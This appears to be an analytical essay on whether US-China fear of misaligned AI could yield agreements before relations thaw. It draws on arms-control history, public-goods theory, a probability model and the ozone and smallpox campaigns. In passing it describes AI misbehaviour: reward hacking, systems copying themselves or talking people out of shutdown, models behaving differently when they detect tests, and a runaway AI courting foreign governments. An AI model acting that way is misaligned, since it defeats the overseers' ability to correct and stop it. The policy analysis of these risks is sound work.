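# Can fear of misaligned AI bring rival states to agreement before their relations improve?

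## The argument and the terms it uses

Arms control is diplomacy in which rival states agree to limit, inspect or give up weapons they could use on each other. Since 2023, scientists and retired statesmen have called for similar agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China, the states whose consent matters most, are at odds over Taiwan, trade and computer chips. The question is whether they could make a binding agreement on advanced AI before those disputes ease.

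The United States and China reached a small agreement on AI in November 2026 while their relations were still hostile. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Three days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said American laboratories had to stay ahead, because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

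### Four terms

Rapprochement is a lasting easing of political hostility between two states that goes beyond a single summit or deal. Journalists use the word more loosely. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, wrote that the two leaders were trying to sustain a "fragile rapprochement" at their third meeting of the year. But their trade truce ran only to 10 January 2027, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that their September summit in Washington launched a dialogue on AI but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved. That looks like a temporary improvement in a hostile relationship, though the distinction between this and rapprochement is unclear. If the two governments sign a serious agreement during such a period, both those who think political relations must improve first and those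 who disagree will cite it as evidence, which makes the case hard to learn from.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users meant it to have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may specify the objective badly. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Second, a system may behave well in training for the wrong reason, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour there but lead to different behaviour once the system is used elsewhere. A misaligned system could do great harm without malice, as a by-product of some other aim, for instance by using up resources that people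 need.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. Misalignment does not necessarily lead to loss of control. For example, engineers who catch a model cheating on a coding test can retrain it. The fear is of a misaligned system too capable to be corrected this way, one that could copy itself across the internet or talk people out of switching it off.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all tasks that matter. Rendall and colleagues distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), however, the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". So when Bessent says "SI", he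 means AI in general, and a communiqué on "super intelligence" is not evidence that either government worries about machines smarter than people.

### The view that arms control follows politics

Many people who study arms control would expect Washington and Beijing to agree on little until their relations improve. Rumer (2018), in *A Farewell to Arms . . . Control*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls arms control a continuation of politics and supports the claim with the American-Soviet record. The two powers signed their first caps on long-range missiles and missile defences in 1972, after Richard Nixon made overtures to the Soviet leadership. They signed a second set of caps, SALT II, in June 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December and Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration. Talks on medium-range missiles collapsed in the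 early 1980s, but after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the two states signed a treaty in 1987 abolishing that whole class of missile. The New START treaty of 2010 came out of Barack Obama's attempted "reset" with Russia. Writing four years after Russia annexed Crimea, Rumer saw no prospect of another.

A record of this kind shows a correlation without explaining it. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, offers an explanation, arguing that weapons are a symptom of opposed political goals. He quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other". China and Russia want to overturn an international order that the United States wants to keep, so in his view they will not accept meaningful limits on the forces they hope to use to overturn it. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who liked to say that arms control works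 best when states need it least. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily agree to a treaty but have no use for one.

Rumer's claim is mostly about when rivals reach agreements, while Trachtenberg also questions whether those agreements are worth having. He thinks rivals do sometimes sign, but that the agreement then restrains only the honest party. His main example is the 1972 treaty on missile defences, after which, he says, the Soviet Union carried out its greatest build-up of large missiles suited to striking American forces. An agreement signed between enemies would therefore count against Rumer's claim, but it would count against Trachtenberg's only if both sides also kept it.

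Rumer reports exceptions to his pattern. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments into opening a direct line between the Kremlin and the White House the next year. In 1985, before the thaw, the superpowers resumed talks because relations had become so bad. So the pattern is closer to "good relations or a serious fright". This offers some hope that fear of AI could have the same effect, but the fright of the 1960s led to a direct line and, slowly, some talks, while caps on missiles did not come until détente, a decade later.

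Other specialists take distrust as their starting point. Cortino (2025), in *Negotiating Stability*, quotes an unnamed expert who describes arms control treaties as agreements "you make specifically because you don't trust your partner". On this view, counting rules and inspections take the place of trust, so distrust makes an agreement more demanding without ruling it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise cite the Cold War as proof that geopolitical rivals can cooperate substantially. Cortino's own case study, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, fits this view less well. The treaty capped deployed warheads but had no verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep an agreement. Talks on inspections stalled, and the two presidents were able to sign anyway, presumably because the Bush administration no longer regarded Russia as an adversary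 in an arms race. The case shows that governments on friendly enough terms can agree without inspections, but not that inspections make agreement possible between hostile ones.

### The argument from shared danger

Some writers on AI think they can avoid this dispute because misaligned AI, unlike a missile, is a shared threat. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and that states with opposed world views have still worked together on the thinning ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. He writes that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. The central step, which Rendall and colleagues state more exactly, is that no state has an interest in its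 rivals losing control of superintelligence.

Spelled out in full, the argument needs more than that step:

1. Agreements between rivals usually wait for better relations because each side's arms threaten the other.
2. Misaligned AI threatens the state that builds it as much as it threatens the rival.
3. Both governments believe this.
4. The remedy costs neither side an advantage that it values more than the danger removed.
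5. Each side can have assurance that the other complies, without trusting it beforehand.

Conclusion: an agreement on misaligned AI need not wait for rapprochement.

The conclusion is only that hostility does not rule out an agreement. Someone could accept this and still think an agreement unlikely for other reasons. Even so, the argument needs all five premises, and Greminger's essay mainly defends the second and third.

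Much of the argument depends on the word "because" in premise 1, which attributes the trouble to the weapons themselves. A missile that protects one side endangers the other, so each wants proof of good intentions before giving any up. If that is the whole explanation, the pattern does not apply to a different kind of danger. Rumer's history suggests that it is only part of the explanation. Carter shelved SALT II over an invasion that had not changed the number of missiles on either side. Boris Yeltsin's domestic opponents stalled a later treaty, START II, in the Russian parliament. In 2018, Rumer thought the political climate would keep the US Senate from ratifying any arms control agreement with Russia. Legislators who refuse to be seen dealing with an enemy could reject an AI treaty just as easily. However, Washington and Moscow both kept to the SALT II limits for most of the 1980s although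 the treaty never took effect, so bad politics may hinder ratification more than restraint itself.

Premise 3 concerns what governments believe, and supporters of the argument tend to assume it is true. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might work and end, assumes that the signatories would rate the risk from AI about as highly as states rated the risk of nuclear war in the 1960s. It reasons that leading AI figures in both countries signed a 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and that any state willing to negotiate limits would probably share their conviction. But the statement is evidence of what scientists and executives believe, not governments, and the second reason is close to circular because whether states would be willing to negotiate is in doubt. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation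 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Even Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for as long as it remains theoretical.

Even if both governments did believe it, they might still prefer to run the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. This worry underlies premise 4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises it too, noting that the benefits of stronger AI go mainly to whoever develops it, while the catastrophic risks fall on all of humanity. *International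 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on devices built into AI chips to enforce rules, considers a state already inside an agreement. By breaking out, the state would raise its chance of winning the race but lose the reduction in shared risk. An agreement is therefore more stable the more it lowers the chance of catastrophe, because a defector gives up more.

On premise 5, the verification report states confidently that good mechanisms allow countries to coordinate even when they distrust each other substantially. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether states could verify compliance with an agreement to restrict superintelligence, and whether they would tolerate the monitoring. They point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

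### Three grades of agreement

"An agreement on AI" can mean anything from a hotline between governments to a worldwide halt to AI development, and much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics arises because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. This section distinguishes three grades of agreement.

The lightest kind of agreement covers warning and communication. Governments promise to tell each other about serious AI accidents or attacks, and they agree on a line for doing so, called an incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

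Shared safety tests and standards come next. They require governments to agree on which systems need scrutiny, what dangers to test for and what to do with the results. Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds a possible basis for this in national rules that are already similar. South Korean and Chinese frameworks both single out systems trained with around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold. An American executive order of June 2026 started work on a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to the most advanced models before release, and the Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before its own releases. Each country or laboratory adopted these measures independently. An agreement would begin when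 two governments promised each other to run the same tests or to accept each other's results.

The most demanding grade of agreement limits the building of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a detailed proposal of this kind, motivated mainly by concern about misalignment. It would allow for a long halt. To enforce the halt, inspectors would have to locate existing AI chips, and the parties would monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. The proposal assumes that some states will refuse to join and that even the willing ones will not trust each other.

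The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions fits none of the three neatly. It restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves both countries free to build whatever AI they like.

The answer to the opening question may differ by grade, because the premises matter more for some grades than for others. A government that calls its rival about a runaway system gives away little, and nobody has to inspect anything first. Common tests require more disclosure, since examining a model for dangerous capabilities also reveals how capable it is. In a halt, each side risks falling behind if the other cheats. Trachtenberg, though sceptical, accepts open and regular communication between adversaries and objects only when it becomes negotiation. Greminger wants a light framework of shared definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses, which falls within the lower two grades, well short of a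 halt.

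## What kind of danger misaligned AI is

According to Premise 2, misaligned AI threatens the state that builds it as much as it threatens the rival. Brian Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, concludes that in the face of existential risks humanity "has no choice but to come together". But besides who would suffer from a danger, a government wants to know who or what causes the harm and whether causing it gives the causer an advantage over others. The table below answers these three questions for eight dangers.

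| Danger | Who or what causes it | Who suffers | Does causing it bring an advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | Nature | Everyone | No |
| Ozone loss | Makers and users of certain chemicals, in many countries | Everyone, but countries near the poles most | A small commercial one |
| Natural pandemic | Nature, sometimes helped by governments that hide outbreaks | Everyone, unevenly | No, though a government may protect its image or trade by hiding an outbreak |
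| Accidental missile launch | One state's armed forces, by mistake | The target, then the launching state if the target fires back | The launch brings none, but keeping missiles ready to fire does |
| Deliberate nuclear strike | One government, on purpose | The target, and the attacker if the target can retaliate | Possibly, if the target cannot retaliate |
| AI misuse by non-state actors | Terrorists or criminals | Whichever country they attack | For the group, yes; for either government, normally no |
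| A rival's obedient superintelligence | The rival government, on purpose | States without one | Yes, possibly a decisive one |
| A rival's misaligned superintelligence | The rival's developers, by mistake | Everyone, including the rival | Losing control brings none, but trying to build superintelligence may |

A misaligned superintelligence would harm everyone, as an asteroid would, but it would arise as an arms race does, from states seeking an advantage over each other. A government would build one only by accident, while trying to build a machine that obeyed it. The last two rows of the table therefore describe one project with two possible results, and for much of the project's life nobody may know which to expect. A rival that wants to prevent the accident has to interfere with the builder's bid for power as well, and the builder will suspect that the bid is what really worries the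 rival.

Ozone loss is also a by-product. Factories made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for ordinary commercial reasons, and these chemicals damaged the ozone layer. But a country that gave up CFCs lost little. Anomaly (2009), in a review of work on global cooperation, points out that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, and they also had little strategic value. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, and Chatham House describes the prize as "a national strategic advantage that its rivals could not match".

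An accidental missile launch is a closer comparison. Neither side wants one, but both keep missiles ready to fire to deter attack, and that readiness makes accidents possible. A state can reduce the risk with better locks and procedures while keeping its missiles. If alignment were a similar safeguard that builders could add to a powerful system with little delay or difficulty, rivals could reduce the risk of an accident while continuing to compete. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is so easy. In their view, developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so each precaution slows a state down in the race.

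Rival states can agree more easily on misuse by non-state actors than on misalignment, but advocates of cooperation often conflate the two. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common American and Chinese restrictions on what AI models will do, so that terrorists cannot pick whichever country has the laxer ones. Neither government would have to give up anything it wants to do itself. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues that neither country benefits if the other mishandles dangers that cross borders, but his main examples are models that help someone design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks. An agreement on those would be useful but poor evidence that the two states could agree about their own most advanced systems.

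Even a danger from entirely outside politics, such as an asteroid, can have a remedy that worries a rival. The best defence against an asteroid might be a nuclear explosive, and the Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* warns that a programme to build one would severely strain the legal limits on nuclear weapons.

### How many states have to be careful?

Scott Barrett, who studies international cooperation, provides a way to work out how many states have to behave well before everyone is safe. His subject is public goods: benefits from which nobody can be shut out, and which one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Protection from a runaway AI would be one. Since no world government can tax countries to pay for such goods, each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues*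 (2006), Barrett distinguishes three ways in which countries' efforts combine. Write q₁ to qₙ for the efforts of n countries and Q for the protection that all of them get:

- Weakest effort: Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ). A disease that survives in one country is not eradicated, however hard the others tried.
- Total effort: Q = q₁ + … + qₙ. The ozone layer responds to the world's combined emissions, wherever they come from.
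- Single best effort: Q = max(q₁, …, qₙ). One country's discovery of a vaccine can serve the world, and one country's rocket could deflect an asteroid.

The three kinds of problem call for different amounts of diplomacy. Where the single best effort decides the outcome, a country that would gain more than the effort costs will probably pay for it alone. Where the weakest effort decides, every country has to take part, but they may not need to force each other. Barrett's test for disease eradication is whether the last infected country would gain by eliminating the disease once all the others had done so. If it would, countries need only coordinate; otherwise, somebody has to enforce the agreement.

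Preventing loss of control requires two different types of effort. Working out how to make a very capable system obey is a single-best-effort problem, because a method found in one laboratory can be copied in all the others. Applying the method is a weakest-effort problem, because every project capable of building superintelligence would have to do it, and one careless laboratory could release a system that nobody can stop, however careful the others were. Rendall and colleagues refer here to the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a step alone and the least cautious of them determines the outcome.

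Partial restraint still reduces the risk. Suppose five careless projects each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If four stop, it falls to 10%. So total effort affects the likelihood of disaster, even though a single failure is enough to cause one. A complete halt would belong to a further category, "mutual restraint", in which the research group AI Impacts (2016) places nuclear non-proliferation. Countries supply this kind of good by not doing something that many of them have strong reasons to do.

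The first superintelligence could be strong enough to prevent any others, in which case safety would depend on how careful the fastest project is, rather than the least careful one. But if skipping precautions saves time, the fastest project is likely to be among the less careful, so the risk would be much the same in both cases.

Eradicating a disease needs the cooperation of every country, including those at war or without a working health service. AI has a large advantage here, because only a few states and companies can now build the most advanced systems. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) notes that this disparity tends to limit cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore cover most of the weak links, though perhaps not for long. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on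 artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts the best downloadable models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier.

Barrett's test of the last country is less encouraging for AI than for smallpox. The last country to eliminate smallpox could save the cost of vaccination forever. The last careless AI developer, however, might gain a lead over its careful rivals. It would share the risk of catastrophe with them, but it alone would gain the rewards of winning. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) argue that AI races are dangerous when an actor's interest in building AI quickly diverges from the common interest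 in building it safely.

Barrett also expects governments that face a weakest-link danger to spend too little on prevention and too much on limiting the damage. For example, a country that cannot rely on others to stop a bioterrorist attack stockpiles vaccines. Something similar may be happening with AI. In 2026, Casper and colleagues gave "societal resilience", meaning preparation for failures and misuse, its own heading in their research agenda because prevention was leaving gaps. Such preparation seems sensible for cyberattacks, but it is hard to see what a country could stockpile against a superintelligence.

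### Why no state should want its rival to lose control

Because one failure could ruin everyone, Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of their AI. Each state therefore has a reason to share any solution it finds to the alignment problem, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Other states would probably adopt the solution, because they too want systems that obey them. Whoever then deployed superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.

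None of this requires a treaty or inspections, so they think joint safety research might succeed even if limits on AI fail. Casper and colleagues also call safety research an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and believe that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of the resulting knowledge would put the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to their agenda.

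The rule that nobody gains may have exceptions. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor in which a runaway AI sends copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. Such a government might welcome its rival's accident. Wong imagines a rogue state or a fanatical group threatening to release a misaligned AI to extort concessions. These actors would probably be wrong about their own interests, but that would not stop them from acting. Still, both scenarios fit weak or desperate actors better than they fit the United States or China, which have a great deal to lose.

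A more serious gap is that the argument covers only the case where a rival loses control of its superintelligence. Alignment research that keeps the rival's superintelligence from escaping also helps the rival build an obedient one, which moves the project from the last row of the table to the row above. This replaces a danger that both states shared with one that only the outside state faces.

### Three reasons for doubt

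Premise 2 is conditional, so even if a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its maker, governments could ignore the danger because they expect no such thing to exist. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

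With stakes this high, they argue, it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if fears of it are probably unfounded. That is reasonable, but a hawk can say the same about losing the race, since permanent domination by a hostile power would also be an enormous harm. A government therefore cannot decide which of the two to guard against by precaution alone. Evidence from existing systems may help more. Casper and colleagues, whose steering committee included scientists from Berkeley, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, report that AI behaviour that undermines human control is now a major obstacle to safety testing. They regard it as an early warning of loss of control.

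When weaker systems fail, the damage is often local. Castro's example is a self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, which each country can deal with through its own rules. In such cases premise 2 is false, since the builder suffers more than the rival does. The builder then has good reason to be careful even without an agreement, and the rival has little reason to help. The danger becomes shared only when a system is capable enough to spread beyond the people running it, and nobody knows how capable that is. The argument from shared danger is therefore stronger for hypothetical systems than for those officials can examine today.

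The third doubt is whether a careful leading country could manage the danger alone. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that because superintelligence could go badly wrong, the United States should stay well ahead. He expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors very quickly. Getting through it safely might mean pausing for six months in the middle, or moving a large share of computing power from making systems stronger to making them safe. A country with a two-year lead could give up part of it to take either step, but a two-month lead would be too short.

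Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that governments alarmed enough about superintelligence to sign one would also understand that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more, but he argues that a few months of secret work on AI could be decisive. He would offer China a deal only once America was clearly winning. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

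This objection applies more to the last two premises than to premise 2. Those premises concern how burdensome the remedy is and whether each side can be assured that the other complies. Aschenbrenner agrees that a misaligned system would endanger its builder, but he thinks the builder can handle that danger on its own if no rival is close behind.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires Washington to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They also doubt that Washington would use its lead to make AI safer, since the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United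 States, which weakens the claim that an American victory would protect freedom.

The size of the lead is another difficulty. If anyone can download a model that is 3 to 12 months behind the best, no state's lead over any other is much longer than that, at least as measured by released models and common benchmarks. Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up half of a 12-month lead and outlast a 3-month one. Washington has also not guarded its lead consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology have held up much better than those about politics.

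A developer with a rival close behind has less room to be careful, so Aschenbrenner could answer that these are arguments for a larger lead. But the laggard is under pressure too, and if America responds to the danger by pulling further ahead, China has more reason to cut corners. Where the outcome depends on the least careful developer, American caution cannot make up for that. A lead makes everyone safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions and can also stop the laggard from building the same technology later with fewer of them.

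### The same project at 10% and at 90%

*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* observes that the first state to field a decisive AI would threaten all others, either by coercing them or by accidentally losing control of the AI. How a rival sees that state's AI project depends on which of these is more likely.

Imagine that the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and that China is watching. Let p be the chance that the system stays obedient. Let D be the harm that China expects from an obedient American superintelligence, and M the harm that it expects from a misaligned one. American success then contributes p × D to China's expected harm, and American failure contributes (1 − p) × M. China fears success more than failure when

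p > M / (M + D).

Suppose first that China considers the two outcomes equally bad, so the crossing point is a 50% chance of obedience. If the chance is 10%, failure accounts for nine-tenths of the danger, and China's main fear is one that Americans share. If it is 90%, failure accounts for only a tenth, and the project looks to Beijing like a much stronger version of an ordinary weapon.

If China thinks a runaway AI would be ten times as bad as American domination, the crossing point rises to about 91%, so even at 90% it fears a runaway AI slightly more. If it thinks domination would be twice as bad as a runaway AI, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", the crossing point drops to 33%. A believable American promise not to use superintelligence against China would lower D, so the shared danger would remain China's greater fear for longer, but it is hard to see what would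 make such a promise believable.

The same calculation partly supports Rendall and colleagues on sharing alignment research. China's total expected harm is M − p × (M − D), which falls as p rises if M is greater than D. With M at 10 and D at 1, it is 9.1 when the chance of obedience is 10% and 1.9 when the chance is 90%. If the Americans are going to finish the project anyway, China should want it to be safe, and should help if it can. But a government that would have hesitated at 10% may go ahead at 90%. Chinese help would then have raised China's expected harm from zero, had the project never happened, to 1.9.

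Nobody knows p, and the state building the AI is likely to be more optimistic than its rival, or it would not be building it. If Washington puts p at 90% for its own project and Beijing puts it at 10%, Beijing will ask for a halt to prevent an accident, and Washington will take this as a demand to give up a victory it has nearly won. Tests may not settle the disagreement because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently when they do.

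## How hostile states dealt with ozone loss, smallpox and COVID-19

Greminger's evidence that rivals can unite against a shared danger is mostly historical and includes the ozone layer and infectious disease. How far these examples support him depends on how hostile the parties were when they acted, what military or economic value they gave up, and what they had to do to comply. Smallpox is a better example than ozone because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against it during the Vietnam War. But COVID-19 is also an infectious disease, and it worsened relations between the United States and China.

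### The ozone treaties

Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, might be destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In March 1985, governments adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, whose preamble refers only to a "potentially harmful impact" on health and the environment. They promised to do research and share information, but not to cut CFCs.

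In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Delegates adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 (UNEP, *Montreal Protocol Final Act*, 1987), before anyone had proved what caused the hole and while research aircraft were still flying into it to measure its chemistry. Based on a theory, they agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments moved to a full phase-out in the early 1990s, after the evidence had come in. This offers some encouragement to people who want governments to act on misaligned AI before a disaster. However, scientists could test the ozone theory with instruments within a few years, and the precaution was cheap.

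It was so cheap that the United States would have gained by acting alone. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, attributes the Protocol's success largely to this fact. He draws on Barrett, who reports what the US Environmental Protection Agency expected at the time, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
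|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States carries it out alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

The benefit came mainly from preventing illness among Americans, above all skin cancer. Many of those Americans were not yet born, so the figures depend on how much weight one gives to future lives. But acting alone would still have been worthwhile unless the agency had overstated the benefits 65-fold. Sunstein concludes that ozone loss was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by cheating although all would be better off if nobody cheated. The United States did not need to trust the Soviet Union, because American cuts were worth making whatever the Soviets did.

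Two objections limit this explanation. Daniel Magraw, in a comment published with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticises cost-benefit analysis as a method and suggests that other considerations may move governments. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* disputes the more general claim that the Protocol only wrote down what countries would have done anyway. The study estimates how CFC production rose with income per person between 1976 and 1988, before the Protocol took effect, and projects that trend forward to estimate production without a treaty. The Protocol's cuts went well beyond that projection. Both explanations could be right. The United States had its own reasons to cut, while countries just beginning to buy refrigerators probably needed a treaty to hold them back.

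Sunstein compares the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases. Climate change was also a danger that everybody shared, and American relations with Russia were far better in 1997 than in most of the Cold War. But good relations did not make up for the expense of the remedy. Prominent analyses suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than the country would gain, and the Senate had already opposed a treaty of that kind by 95 votes to 0.

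Substitutes for CFCs kept the cost of the ozone treaty down. Sunstein says American companies led the search for them, which gave those companies a commercial reason to support limits. He also reports that the United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, so it had the most to give up, but it also had the firms best placed to sell the replacements. CFCs also had little military value.

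The negotiators still had to win over some countries with concessions and put pressure on others. The Soviet Union had already planned new CFC factories, and a clause in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* accommodated them without naming any country. A party with plants under construction or contracted for before 16 September 1987 could add their output to its 1986 baseline, from which its cuts were measured. The clause applied only if national legislation had provided for the plants before 1987, the party finished them by the end of 1990, when the Soviet five-year plan ended, and its consumption stayed below 0.5 kilograms per person. This was a small concession, because a few more factories would slow the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly. A similar clause in an AI treaty, allowing each side to finish the data centres it had already planned, could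 leave one side far ahead.

Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect, and later had to stop buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would therefore lose customers as more countries joined. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett argues that the Protocol has lessons for climate negotiators, whose agreements lack its firm limits and its means of discouraging free riders. China did not join until 1991, after rich countries had agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes. Western governments still kept some of the sanctions they had imposed on China over the Tiananmen Square killings.

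An AI agreement could use similar pressure, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But threatening to cut off access works best on a country that would otherwise have it freely. The United States already restricts China's access to these chips because the two are rivals, so it would have to offer to lift some of the restrictions, which it sees as protecting its lead.

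Under the Montreal Protocol, each government reported its own production and trade in ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and no foreign inspectors visited its factories. Cheating still happened. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for about five years, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. A five-year delay in catching violations does limited harm to the ozone layer. Air sampling cannot detect an AI training run, however, and detection that slow would be useless in an AI agreement if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months of secret work could be decisive.

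### Did the thaw make the Protocol possible?

Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly when the Soviet Union signed the Montreal Protocol in late December 1987, three weeks after Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the treaty abolishing medium-range missiles. The ozone treaty therefore fits the view that agreements follow improvements in political relations. Governments negotiated the earlier Vienna Convention during the tense early 1980s, but they promised so little in it that it does not refute this view.

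The thaw was probably less important to the American decision. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and the 1987 estimates gave it good reason to go further. Much of its hard bargaining was with its European allies, whose chemical companies wanted weaker limits. Soviet participation might have been harder to secure if relations had been worse, but nobody can tell from this case, because low costs and warmer relations came at the same time.

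Later events are better evidence about hostile states. China accepted an amendment on another group of chemicals in 2021 and the US Senate approved it in 2022, when the two countries were on very bad terms. So an agreement of this kind can survive, and even expand, after relations worsen. This doesn't show that rivals could have created the agreement under the same conditions, and these chemicals also had substitutes.

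### Smallpox and the Cold War

The campaign against smallpox is a stronger challenge to the view that political relations must improve first. According to the Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, the superpowers showed little interest when the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, proposed eradication in 1953. The United States thought it too costly and complicated, and the Soviet Union had left the WHO in a Cold War protest.

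The Soviet Union revived the idea when it returned to the WHO. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela 2010), a history of the campaign, describes how Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, called for a worldwide programme at the WHO's 1958 assembly in Minneapolis. He appealed to countries' self-interest. The Soviet Union had stopped smallpox from spreading at home but still had hundreds of cases a year from abroad, and rich countries had to keep vaccinating against a disease they no longer had. He argued that a coordinated campaign would cost less than vaccinating forever, and he promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year.

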